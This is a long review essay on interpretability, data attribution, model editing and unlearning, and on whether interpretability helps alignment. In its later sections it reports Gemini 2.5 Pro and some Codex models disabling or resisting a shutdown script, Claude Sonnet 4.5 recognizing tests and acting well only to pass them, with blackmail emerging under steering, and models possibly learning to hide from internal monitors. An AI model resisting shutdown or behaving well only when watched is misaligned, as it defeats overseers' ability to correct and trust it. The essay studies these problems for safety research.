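Rosser and Lee favor the idea that Olmo 3 already had an assistant persona before fine-tuning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If the assistant already tends to present both sides of a question, any data that brings out the assistant, even programming problems, will bring out that habit too.

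Another test supports this for most of the behaviors. Rosser and Lee cut off answers from Ai2's fine-tuned model just before a behavior appeared, then had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model usually showed the behavior too. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, so fine-tuning probably taught those two. But deleting the blamed data removed only refusal, so the persona account doesn't explain why the model still validated feelings.

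The Gemini results also rule out a simple version of this account. Changing the teacher's answers removed two of the three traits, so pretraining had not made those two permanent. The traits also responded differently to the changes, whereas they should have responded in the same way if all three belonged to one "Gemini" character.

The behavior may also be underspecified, meaning that the training prompts don't show the model how to act in the test situation. The model then falls back on what it learned in pretraining, and deleting examples doesn't supply the missing guidance. Distress is the best candidate, because it depended on the prompts and not on the teacher. Gemini's base model also ended up with more distress than Olmo's after training on the same data. However, Google DeepMind couldn't tell whether Gemini's own prompts failed to specify the behavior or included frustrating situations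 that taught it. Date confusion fits less well. When the researchers removed the date prompts, the result depended on who had written the remaining answers, so the model was not falling back on pretraining alone.

### Weaknesses of influence scores

EK-FAC had already done poorly on the planted financial advice, where deletion could work. Other studies suggest several reasons.

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model on sentences that state facts, then tested whether attribution methods could find the sentences behind each fact. They scored each method by 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, averaged over many facts. BM25, which doesn't use the model, scored 0.78. A method that compares the model's internal representations scored 0.64, and one that compares gradients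 scored 0.49, or 0.62 with gradients from pretraining.

Both attribution methods worked best at the embedding layer, where the model first looks up each word. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the representation method succeeds largely by matching similar words. This is less clear for the gradient method, because gradients carry information about context back to that layer. When the facts were invented and the wording was more varied, the gradient method ranked a correct sentence first every time, scoring 1.00 against 0.88 for BM25.

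Akyürek and colleagues also describe a saturation problem. If a model already knows a fact before fine-tuning, its loss on that fact starts near zero and so does the gradient, which leaves nothing to attribute. The same would apply to a habit that Olmo 3 had before fine-tuning.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mixed 20 harmful examples with increasing numbers of harmless ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each mixture. They then attributed the model's harmful answers to training examples. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was harmful under each of two methods, the influence method that did best on the two more diluted mixtures and a comparison of internal representations.

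| Harmful share of the data | Influence function | Similar representations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

The influence function scored 8%, no better than chance. Comparing representations was much more reliable for the top example, but it ranked only about half of the harmful examples near the top, which is a serious limit for anyone who wants to delete them all.

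Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating $H^{-1}$, the difficulty of telling when fine-tuning has converged, and a mismatch between changes in weights and changes in behavior. As evidence of the mismatch, they report that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far, although only harmful fine-tuning made the model unsafe. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an influence function also depends on the direction of the weight change, through the gradient of the behavior.

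They didn't test EK-FAC. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this approximation to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, and found its estimates competitive with those of much slower methods. This is evidence that the approximation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that deleting the highest-scoring training examples will change a behavior.

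*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested the effect of repetition by teaching Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so that only known documents could have taught them. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. For TRAK, another gradient-based method, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the invented facts. Comparing representations did badly throughout, so its success with harmful examples doesn't carry over to every task.

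Much of the trouble came from averaging over whole documents when only a few tokens stated the fact. The usual loss makes this worse, because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident:

$$\nabla\bigl(-\log p\bigr) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. If the model gives the key word a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is only 1% of the gradient on the right. Using the gradient on the right and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

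The changes also helped with the real facts that Akyürek and colleagues had collected. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy on those facts by 46%, compared with 30% before. Better scores can therefore make deletion more effective when a model learns a fact from a limited set of documents, but they would do little about a habit that Olmo 3 picks up from programming problems alone.

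## Checking that the fix holds and does no other damage

Developers usually test a fix right after making it, with prompts much like the ones they used to design it. A fix can pass that test and still fail when someone rewords the question. It can also damage abilities that nobody tested, or wear off when the developer next fine-tunes the model.

Fixes applied where a model looks up a fact have held up better when prompts are reworded than fixes applied at locations chosen by causal tracing. It is less clear whether choosing the right location helps a fix survive later training, because the experiments with the most favorable results changed the repair method as well as the location. In the best-controlled comparison, changing exactly the right weights worked no better than changing random ones, but that comparison didn't include later training.

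### Rewording the question and following the consequences

Paraphrased prompts should vary the format as well as the wording. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts using prompts written as questions, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" Even when an edit succeeded, the model failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time when the prompt was a sentence to complete.

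A fix should also change whatever follows from the corrected fact. For example, if Lionel Messi joins another team, his league may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests such consequences with RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits. The three editing methods it tried on five language models changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the other checks, with an average score below 50% according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best, and it requires neither attribution nor a change to the weights.

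Newer methods have solved part of the problem. The table compares MEMIT with SUIT's own method and AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that tries to leave a set of other facts unchanged. *SUIT* (2025) reports these scores for 100 edits to facts about popular subjects. The examples, from Cohen and colleagues, concern an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas.

| What the model should get right | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
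|---|---|---|---|
| Prince is Nicholas's sibling | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has a sibling called Nicholas | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Prince's mother is unchanged | 22% | 60% | 50% |

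Models edited with AlphaEdit or SUIT recognize the subject under another name and preserve the existing siblings. But no method passed any test that required the model to recall the edited fact from a description of the subject. These are hard cases because the subjects are popular, and Cohen and colleagues found that edits to popular subjects cause more logical errors.

A fix can also change answers it wasn't meant to change. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that learned a new fact from synthetic documents and, without extra precautions in training, tended to mention it in answers to unrelated questions.

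### Damage from many edits

A developer will probably need to fix more than one thing. Gupta and colleagues made up to 1,000 edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. With ROME, nearly every edit succeeded until somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th. Well before that point, the edits were also changing facts about similar subjects and lowering the model's scores on ordinary language tasks. Then a single edit disabled the model. Almost all the earlier edits were lost, new ones no longer worked, and the model failed at every task. These "disabling edits" moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did.

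Before the collapse, models edited with ROME lost earlier edits much more slowly than fine-tuned models did. This advantage must have come from the form of the edit rather than its location, because the fine-tuning changed the same layer.

Located edits have also done poorly in later tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), which tested successive edits under more realistic conditions, one form of fine-tuning had an average success rate of 40.5%, and all the other methods averaged 9.3%. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and method did no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The three were Qwen edited with AlphaEdit, and Mistral edited with either MEMIT or an aggressive form of LoRA. Because LoRA was among them, the damage isn't specific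 to located edits. It isn't obvious why Qwen still scored 60.5% after being edited with MEMIT.

In all these runs, every edit still succeeded and neighboring facts looked normal. A developer who checked only those two things would not have noticed that the model was useless.

### What later training can undo

Unlearning means training a model to lose some knowledge or ability. Deeb and Roger (2024) found in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that unlearning often suppresses knowledge without removing it. After further training, models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on facts from pretraining. For facts the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. Experiments that use such fine-tuned facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

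Edits that add a fact can fade too. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning often weakens them, especially in smaller models and when the fine-tuning updates all the weights. Sometimes the model then gives an answer that is neither the old one nor the new one.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edited facts are fragile because they are concentrated in one layer, while facts from pretraining are spread over many. If so, targeting a fix narrowly may make it easier to erase. In that study, freezing the edited layer during later fine-tuning helped preserve the edits. But *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* found that training only the other layers could also remove edits, so freezing the edited layer is not a reliable safeguard.

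The problem also occurs outside language models. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) finds that concepts erased from generative models can return when the models are later adapted, and argues for checking safety throughout a model's life instead of only once.

### Aiming at the lookup

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for targeting a fix at specific parts of a model. It studies Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports. It distinguishes the early MLPs that look up an athlete's sport from the later parts that turn it into an answer. Editing the later parts can block the usual answer while leaving the sport available through any other path in the model.

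To find the lookup, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the MLPs where probe accuracy rose quickly. They compared training these MLPs with training randomly chosen parts and parts chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching, which both measure effects on the final answer. All four targets had the same number of parameters.

The table shows accuracy after the models unlearned the sport of every basketball player. Lower is better in the two middle columns. Guessing among the four sports would score 25% on multiple choice.

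| Parts trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The repair based on attribution patching looked perfect on the original prompt, but the model retained most of the answers. Training the whole model would have worked much better than training the parts chosen by attribution to the output. The lookup's lead over the whole model is harder to interpret because both scores are below chance. The random parts are a weak control because training them barely changed the original answers. They may have needed different settings, since Guo and colleagues reused the ones they had tuned for causal tracing.

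A second task provides more convincing evidence. Guo and colleagues changed models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a false new sport, then tested whether the models used it in multiple-choice answers. Only the lookup edits carried over well to these answers, beating causal tracing and whole-model training by more than 40%. They also outperformed edits to random MLPs.

The evidence on durability is weaker. After further training on some of the original facts, the models recovered up to 63% of the others when causal tracing was used to choose which parts to edit, but only about 20% when the edits targeted the lookup. But the paper's appendix describes training the whole model or random parts of it as "competitive" with targeting the lookup on this test, so the 63% figure mainly shows that causal tracing was a poor way to choose the parts. On CounterFact, no more than 7% returned with any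 method, so that test couldn't show which method was more durable.

This success also required more than an attribution score. The researchers used earlier work on how models recall facts to decide which stage to target, then located that stage by hand.

### Testing the right weights against random ones

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) first tested three existing methods for locating knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B. The models had to forget 10% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each method selected value vectors, which are the vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the hidden state. Restricting unlearning to a random 10% of these vectors balanced forgetting and retention better than restricting it to the 10% chosen by any of the three methods.

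The methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go:

1. They trained a model on only the authors it should remember.
2. They taught it the other authors while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors.
3. They made it unlearn those authors, changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Each choice received a score from 0 to 1 that combined how well it removed the unwanted answers and how well it kept the others as unlearning progressed. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the average scores for the right vectors and the random ones never differed by more than 0.007, and no difference was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3).

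This is strong evidence that a model can forget equally well through changes in different places. It doesn't show that the forgetting is equally durable, because the experiment didn't test how much of the knowledge further training would restore. Lee and colleagues also caution that they examined only MLPs, and that knowledge confined to chosen vectors may behave differently from knowledge learned in the usual way.

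Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, did test durability. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and confined what the model learned about each group of people to a known 5% of most of its weights. This let them measure how precisely an unlearning method targeted the weights storing the unwanted details. The score is the chance that a random weight storing those details shows more sign of the change than a random weight that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

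The best existing method scored 0.515, while an oracle restricted to the right weights scored 0.915. After further training, the oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but it and the best ordinary method were equally resistant to leaking phone numbers and driver's licenses.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But the oracle also used a different training objective from the methods it beat, and they don't report results for that objective on randomly chosen weights. The low precision scores are also partly a result of the design, because the right weights were scattered at random and a method that chooses whole layers or modules could hardly have singled them out. However, precision was no better within the chosen modules.

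Lee's random control and LACUNA's durability test need to be combined in one experiment, ideally on knowledge from ordinary pretraining. Until then, the two results are compatible, because editing the wrong weights may be enough to suppress an answer but not to remove the knowledge behind it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) supports a role for location, arguing that robust unlearning concentrates on weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge and avoids those that matter for the rest. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) reports up to 38% less relearning from editing the parameters that encode a concept than from other methods, but that comparison, too, changes both the method and the target.

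### Locations that move during training

Attribution describes the model before the fix, but the fix may change which components matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked this in *Navigating by Old Maps* while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The set of important attention components changed considerably, while the set of important MLP components changed less.

The researchers then trained only the 800 components that mattered most before fine-tuning, or 800 random ones. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, but the chosen components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. For unlearning biology knowledge, which depends more on MLPs, the chosen components had a small advantage, with 73.6% forgetting and 45.7% accuracy on an unrelated task, compared with 71.6% and 44.1% for the random ones. When the researchers instead chose the components that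 mattered after a full round of fine-tuning, the advantage on arithmetic was large, but a developer would have to train the model once to find those components.

Knowledge can also be removed durably without first locating it in the model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a randomly initialized model trained to imitate an unlearned one relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did. During the original training, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) chose which weights would store the knowledge, then removed it from them. Recovering the knowledge took 350 training steps, as many as for a model that never saw the filtered-out data, compared with 50 after ordinary unlearning. Both approaches require far more training than an edit.

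### A protocol for one bias

Suppose a hiring model recommends men for interviews 10 percentage points more often than women with identical résumés. A developer ablates the features that attribution links to this gap. Before looking at the results, they set the following limits. These are only illustrative and should depend on how the company uses the model.

| Check | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
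| Direct effect | 1,000 new résumés, each with a man's and a woman's name | The 95% interval for the gap stays within 2 points of zero |
| Rewording and indirect cues | New job descriptions and answer formats; women's colleges or sports teams instead of names | Same limit for each variation |
| Related decisions | Rankings, suggested salaries and written evaluations | No gap above a limit set for each |
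| Unrelated abilities | Telling strong candidates from weak ones, translating pronouns, general knowledge | A loss of at most 1 point on each |
| Later changes | All of the above after the next planned fine-tuning, with three seeds, and after any further edits | Every limit still holds |

Whether a fix passes depends partly on the sample size. With a sample of 1,000, if changing the name reverses 5% of the decisions, the gap has a standard error of about 0.7 points ($\sqrt{0.05/1000}$). A measured gap of 0.5 points would then pass, because its interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.9, but a gap of 1 point would fail, because its interval reaches 2.4.

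A fix that meets every requirement is successful. To judge the attribution as well, the developer runs the same checks on ablations of random features and on plain fine-tuning. Suppose the gap falls to 0.5 points after ablating the attributed features, 8 points after ablating random ones and 0.5 points after fine-tuning. After the next planned training run, the gap is 4 points for the model with the attributed features ablated and still 0.5 points for the fine-tuned model. The attributed features were better targets than random ones, but ablating them has failed as a fix, so the developer should use fine-tuning. If the two results after the training run were reversed, attribution would have led to the better fix.

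## Whether interpretability is worth the effort for alignment

The hiring developer can choose fine-tuning with some confidence because they can measure the gap in interview rates after each repair. Alignment researchers also worry about faults they can't measure this way, such as a model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test. The value of interpretability depends largely on which kind of fault matters more.

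For faults that show up in behavior, the results so far favor trying simple methods first and turning to a model's internals when those fail. For hidden faults, the main argument for internal tools doesn't depend on those results, and there is little direct evidence.

### Judging research by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by its actionability, meaning the decisions people make because of it. They rate work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to an exact procedure. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps with something outside interpretability research.

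Anthropic's explanation of Claude's Russian answers rates fairly high on concreteness because it identified specific fine-tuning data, but low on validation because Anthropic published no retraining test. ROME, a method for editing facts, rates high on both, and Orgad and colleagues list it among the field's successes. Yet causal tracing, which inspired ROME, was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. So a high rating shows that an action works, but not that every finding behind it was needed.

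Orgad and colleagues' strongest argument is about incentives. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat existing ones on a shared benchmark. Interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve", and can publish without showing that anyone could use the result. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable.

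They don't expect every project to pay off at once. A 2021 study that described MLPs as key-value memories recommended no action, but ROME and other editing methods later built on it.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now starts from a safety problem it expects in future models, then picks a proxy task that can be measured in today's models and should track progress on that problem. It tries prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated.

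Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of that year. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned more once it tried SAEs on specific tasks, including detecting harmful requests, where ordinary probes did better.

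A later experiment supports the team's doubts about reconstruction scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it.

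Nanda still considers SAEs good at suggesting explanations that investigators hadn't thought of. They work less well than simpler tools when someone already knows which concept to detect or change. The repairs described earlier fit this pattern. An SAE showed that two different faults shared a feature for outraged political writing. The researchers who reduced hiring bias already knew they wanted to remove race and gender, so they didn't need an SAE.

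The team fixed a case of shutdown resistance with simple methods, without examining the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told while solving math problems that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The diagnosis may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

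Good results on a proxy task can also be misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now". The detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that plans its deception more carefully.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that this approach combines the disadvantages of two others. Researchers who work with internals have to do extra work, but they compete with people who try whatever improves the score. Projects then survive because they scored better, whether or not they explained anything. Yogesh expects progress in changing a model's behavior to crowd out progress in understanding the model, because changes in behavior are easier to measure.

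This is a risk if the only proxy tasks are repairs. But Google DeepMind also accepts tests of understanding, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behavior. CHIVE ran almost the same test, and adding internal tools to the transcript didn't improve the predictions. That result also counts against the tools as a way to understand behavior, at least for causes in the prompt.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defends research with no immediate use, citing Galileo as an example. Spyglasses were useful for spotting ships, but Galileo pointed one at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, but argues that too many interpretability researchers already prefer it, so the next researcher would do more good on a practical problem. A list of successful and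 failed repairs can't settle this disagreement, because it leaves out whatever today's basic research will make possible later.

Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for continuing to pursue a full understanding of models. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals little, while a programmer using a proper debugger may discover several wrong assumptions at once. Knowing why a safety method works should also help predict when it will stop working, which matters if future models are very different.

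Gao's evidence of progress comes from small models. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behavior. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a channel is a small part of a head). But they trained new models with sparse connections to do this, and they haven't yet shown that the approach works on existing models. Gao also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding anyone has devised.

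One commenter doubts that the goal is attainable, because a person can't keep every detail of a large model in mind, and any part they haven't examined might invalidate their explanation. Backup heads make even an approximate explanation hard to trust. The commenter still wants some researchers to pursue the ambitious approach, because its results may carry over better to very different systems.

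### What a reading is worth

Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, complains that both Orgad's checklist and Google DeepMind's proxy tasks leave "concrete task" undefined. Decision theory defines a task by the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information the person has, and a score for each combination of action and state. The value of a signal $V$ is then

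$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid v]\Bigr] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

where $s$ is the true state, $a$ the action and $u$ the score. The first term is the best average score possible with the signal, and the second is the best possible without it.

Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and an internal reading flags 12 of those 20 and 16 of the 80 sound ones. Blocking a sound model counts as a loss of 1. The table shows the total loss under three policies.

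| Policy | Releasing a faulty model costs 1 | Releasing a faulty model costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 20 | 60 |
| Block the flagged models | 24 | 40 |
| Block every model | 80 | 80 |
| Value of the reading | 0 | 20 |

An accuracy figure alone can't show whether a tool is worth using. The reading is equally accurate in both columns, but it saves 20 in the second and nothing in the first, where the best policy is to ignore it.

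Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) also prove, in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, that an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker who has the input and the model's prediction if it can be computed from those two, because it adds no information. Such explanations can help only by drawing real people's attention to information they would otherwise miss.

In one study that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words that an attribution method scored highly raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of the benefit may therefore have come from having any highlights at all. Similarly, for models that answer questions about pictures, random image regions worked as well as relevant ones.

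Guo and colleagues also had a language model play an auditor deciding whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Seeing the top one or two SAE features didn't improve its accuracy, and seeing five improved it by 4 points. An ideal auditor could have got nearly all the available benefit from three features. The features were informative, but the simulated auditor used them poorly. A person might do better or worse.

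In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should work out definitions and tests like these before inventing more methods. They had a language model classify 617 papers on explaining models from three major conferences. It found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About three quarters said explanations had helped significantly or moderately, but 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, so some of the reported benefit may be imaginary.

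Deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a good theory of it, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that its researchers could at least see their accuracy scores rising, while explanation research has no comparable signal. They exempt work on internals that aims only at scientific understanding, so they don't disagree with Bau. But a good definition doesn't make a method useful. Causal tracing was precisely defined and still didn't show where to edit.

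### The skeptical and hopeful cases

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for scaling back attempts to reverse-engineer models. They say nobody can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to understand without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They describe five lines of research that disappointed after early excitement. In one, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla that performed a single task, but those parts explained the behavior less well when the task's format changed slightly.

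Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which is too strong for the whole field. For example, removing the preference pairs that a probe ranked highest fixed most of a safety fault in OLMo 2. Their criticism of saliency maps is also too broad, because it applies to guided backpropagation but not to plain gradients or Grad-CAM. However, the OLMo 2 repair used a direction across many neurons, not a detailed account of how the model works, and Hendrycks and Hiscott favor research that uses such directions. The results so far support that research much more than they support reverse engineering.

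Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In an April 2025 essay, he predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Part of his argument, according to the notes in *Dario Amodei — The Urgency of Interpretability*, is that a misaligned model might seek power or deceive people without detectable signs in its behavior.

The best evidence for this hope is the auditing game, which agents won more often with a natural language autoencoder than without it, though even with it they won fewer than one game in six. The tool helped, but an MRI that missed the problem that often would be a weak safeguard. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a real MRI shows which brain regions are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, so the comparison fits their preferred approach better than it fits reverse engineering.

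In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) supports the field but could not yet name a success story in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the system prompt and the later stages of training. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's internals. If personally liable for a model's risks, Potts would put most near-term effort into adversarial testing, but would still invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, expecting behavioral tests to fail eventually.

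### A model that recognizes tests

Soon afterward, one of Anthropic's tests did fail. The rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing alignment tests dropped to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

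A model can score 0% whether it behaves well everywhere or only in tests. More realistic tests could distinguish the two cases, but they are hard to make. Google DeepMind notes that a model can recognize text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing test scenarios.

The proof by Guo and colleagues covers only explanations computable from the input and the prediction, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from internal tools here. Two models can give identical answers to every test question and still differ internally. Examining their internal activity could then provide information that is in neither transcript. This is the strongest argument for internal tools, and it would hold even if prompts and fine-tuning outperformed them in every comparison on ordinary faults.

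It shows only that such a reading could help, however. In Sonnet's case, the measured change combines two effects:

$$\underbrace{8\% - 0\%}_{\text{measured rise}} = \text{effect of not recognizing the test} + \text{side effects of steering}$$

Google DeepMind raises the possibility that the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused bad behavior the model would never have shown in real use. The team doesn't believe this happened, but the concern is reasonable, since steering with a single persona feature made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned.

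Lindsey's team also found several directions that completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests but didn't make it blackmail anyone. Perhaps those directions left some unspoken awareness of being tested in place, or perhaps the directions that did produce blackmail added something harmful. We can't tell which from the blackmail rate. Picking the direction that produced the most blackmail would mean assuming the first explanation is right, so Google DeepMind warns against choosing directions that way.

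The method was also very simple. Lindsey's team took the difference in activity between two contrasting prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. SAEs did no better. As in the hiring experiment, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to change, so this is evidence that access to internals is useful, not that attribution is. The method also improved a test rather than repairing the model.

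Internal tools might also stop working if developers rely on them too heavily. One commenter on Gao's post argues that training a model against an internal signal rewards it for hiding whatever the signal detects. The commenter hopes that deeper understanding would be harder to evade. *BLOCK-EM* partly supports the worry, since the misalignment it suppressed came back by other routes.

### Why ordinary repairs are weak evidence about hidden faults

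Simple methods did well on ordinary faults partly because people could see the fault and check whether it was gone. For example, researchers could measure the biography classifier's accuracy on female professors after deleting gendered words, and a misaligned model's score after fine-tuning it on secure code. But if a model already scores 0% because it recognizes the test, it may still score 0% after fine-tuning, whether or not it has improved. The success of simple methods on visible faults is therefore weak evidence that they will work on hidden ones.

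The successes of attribution don't carry over easily to the search for hidden faults either. In the successful cases, researchers could retrain or edit the model, see whether the behavior changed, and discard the attributions that didn't lead to a fix. Someone looking for a hidden fault may have to act on an attribution without that check.

Attribution's tie with a simpler method on the biographies is weak evidence about cases where the simpler method is unavailable. Misleading internal evidence is more worrying, such as Claude's deception features in the calculation test and some descriptions of internal activity in CHIVE. Such errors could be just as common when nobody can check for them. They are still only indirect evidence about alignment, because a model might represent a plan to deceive more clearly than a confusion about the names `min` and `max`.

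In the table of release policies, the benefit of the reading depends heavily on error rates that nobody can measure directly for hidden faults. When each faulty release counts as a loss of 3, the reading reduced the total loss by 20 because it flagged only 16 of the 80 sound models. If it flagged 32 of them, the reduction would be 4. If it also caught only 10 of the 20 faulty models instead of 12, blocking the flagged models would lead to a loss of 62, more than releasing everything, and the reading would be worthless. Researchers can estimate these error rates on models with planted faults, but tools that did well on one kind of planted model often did badly on another.
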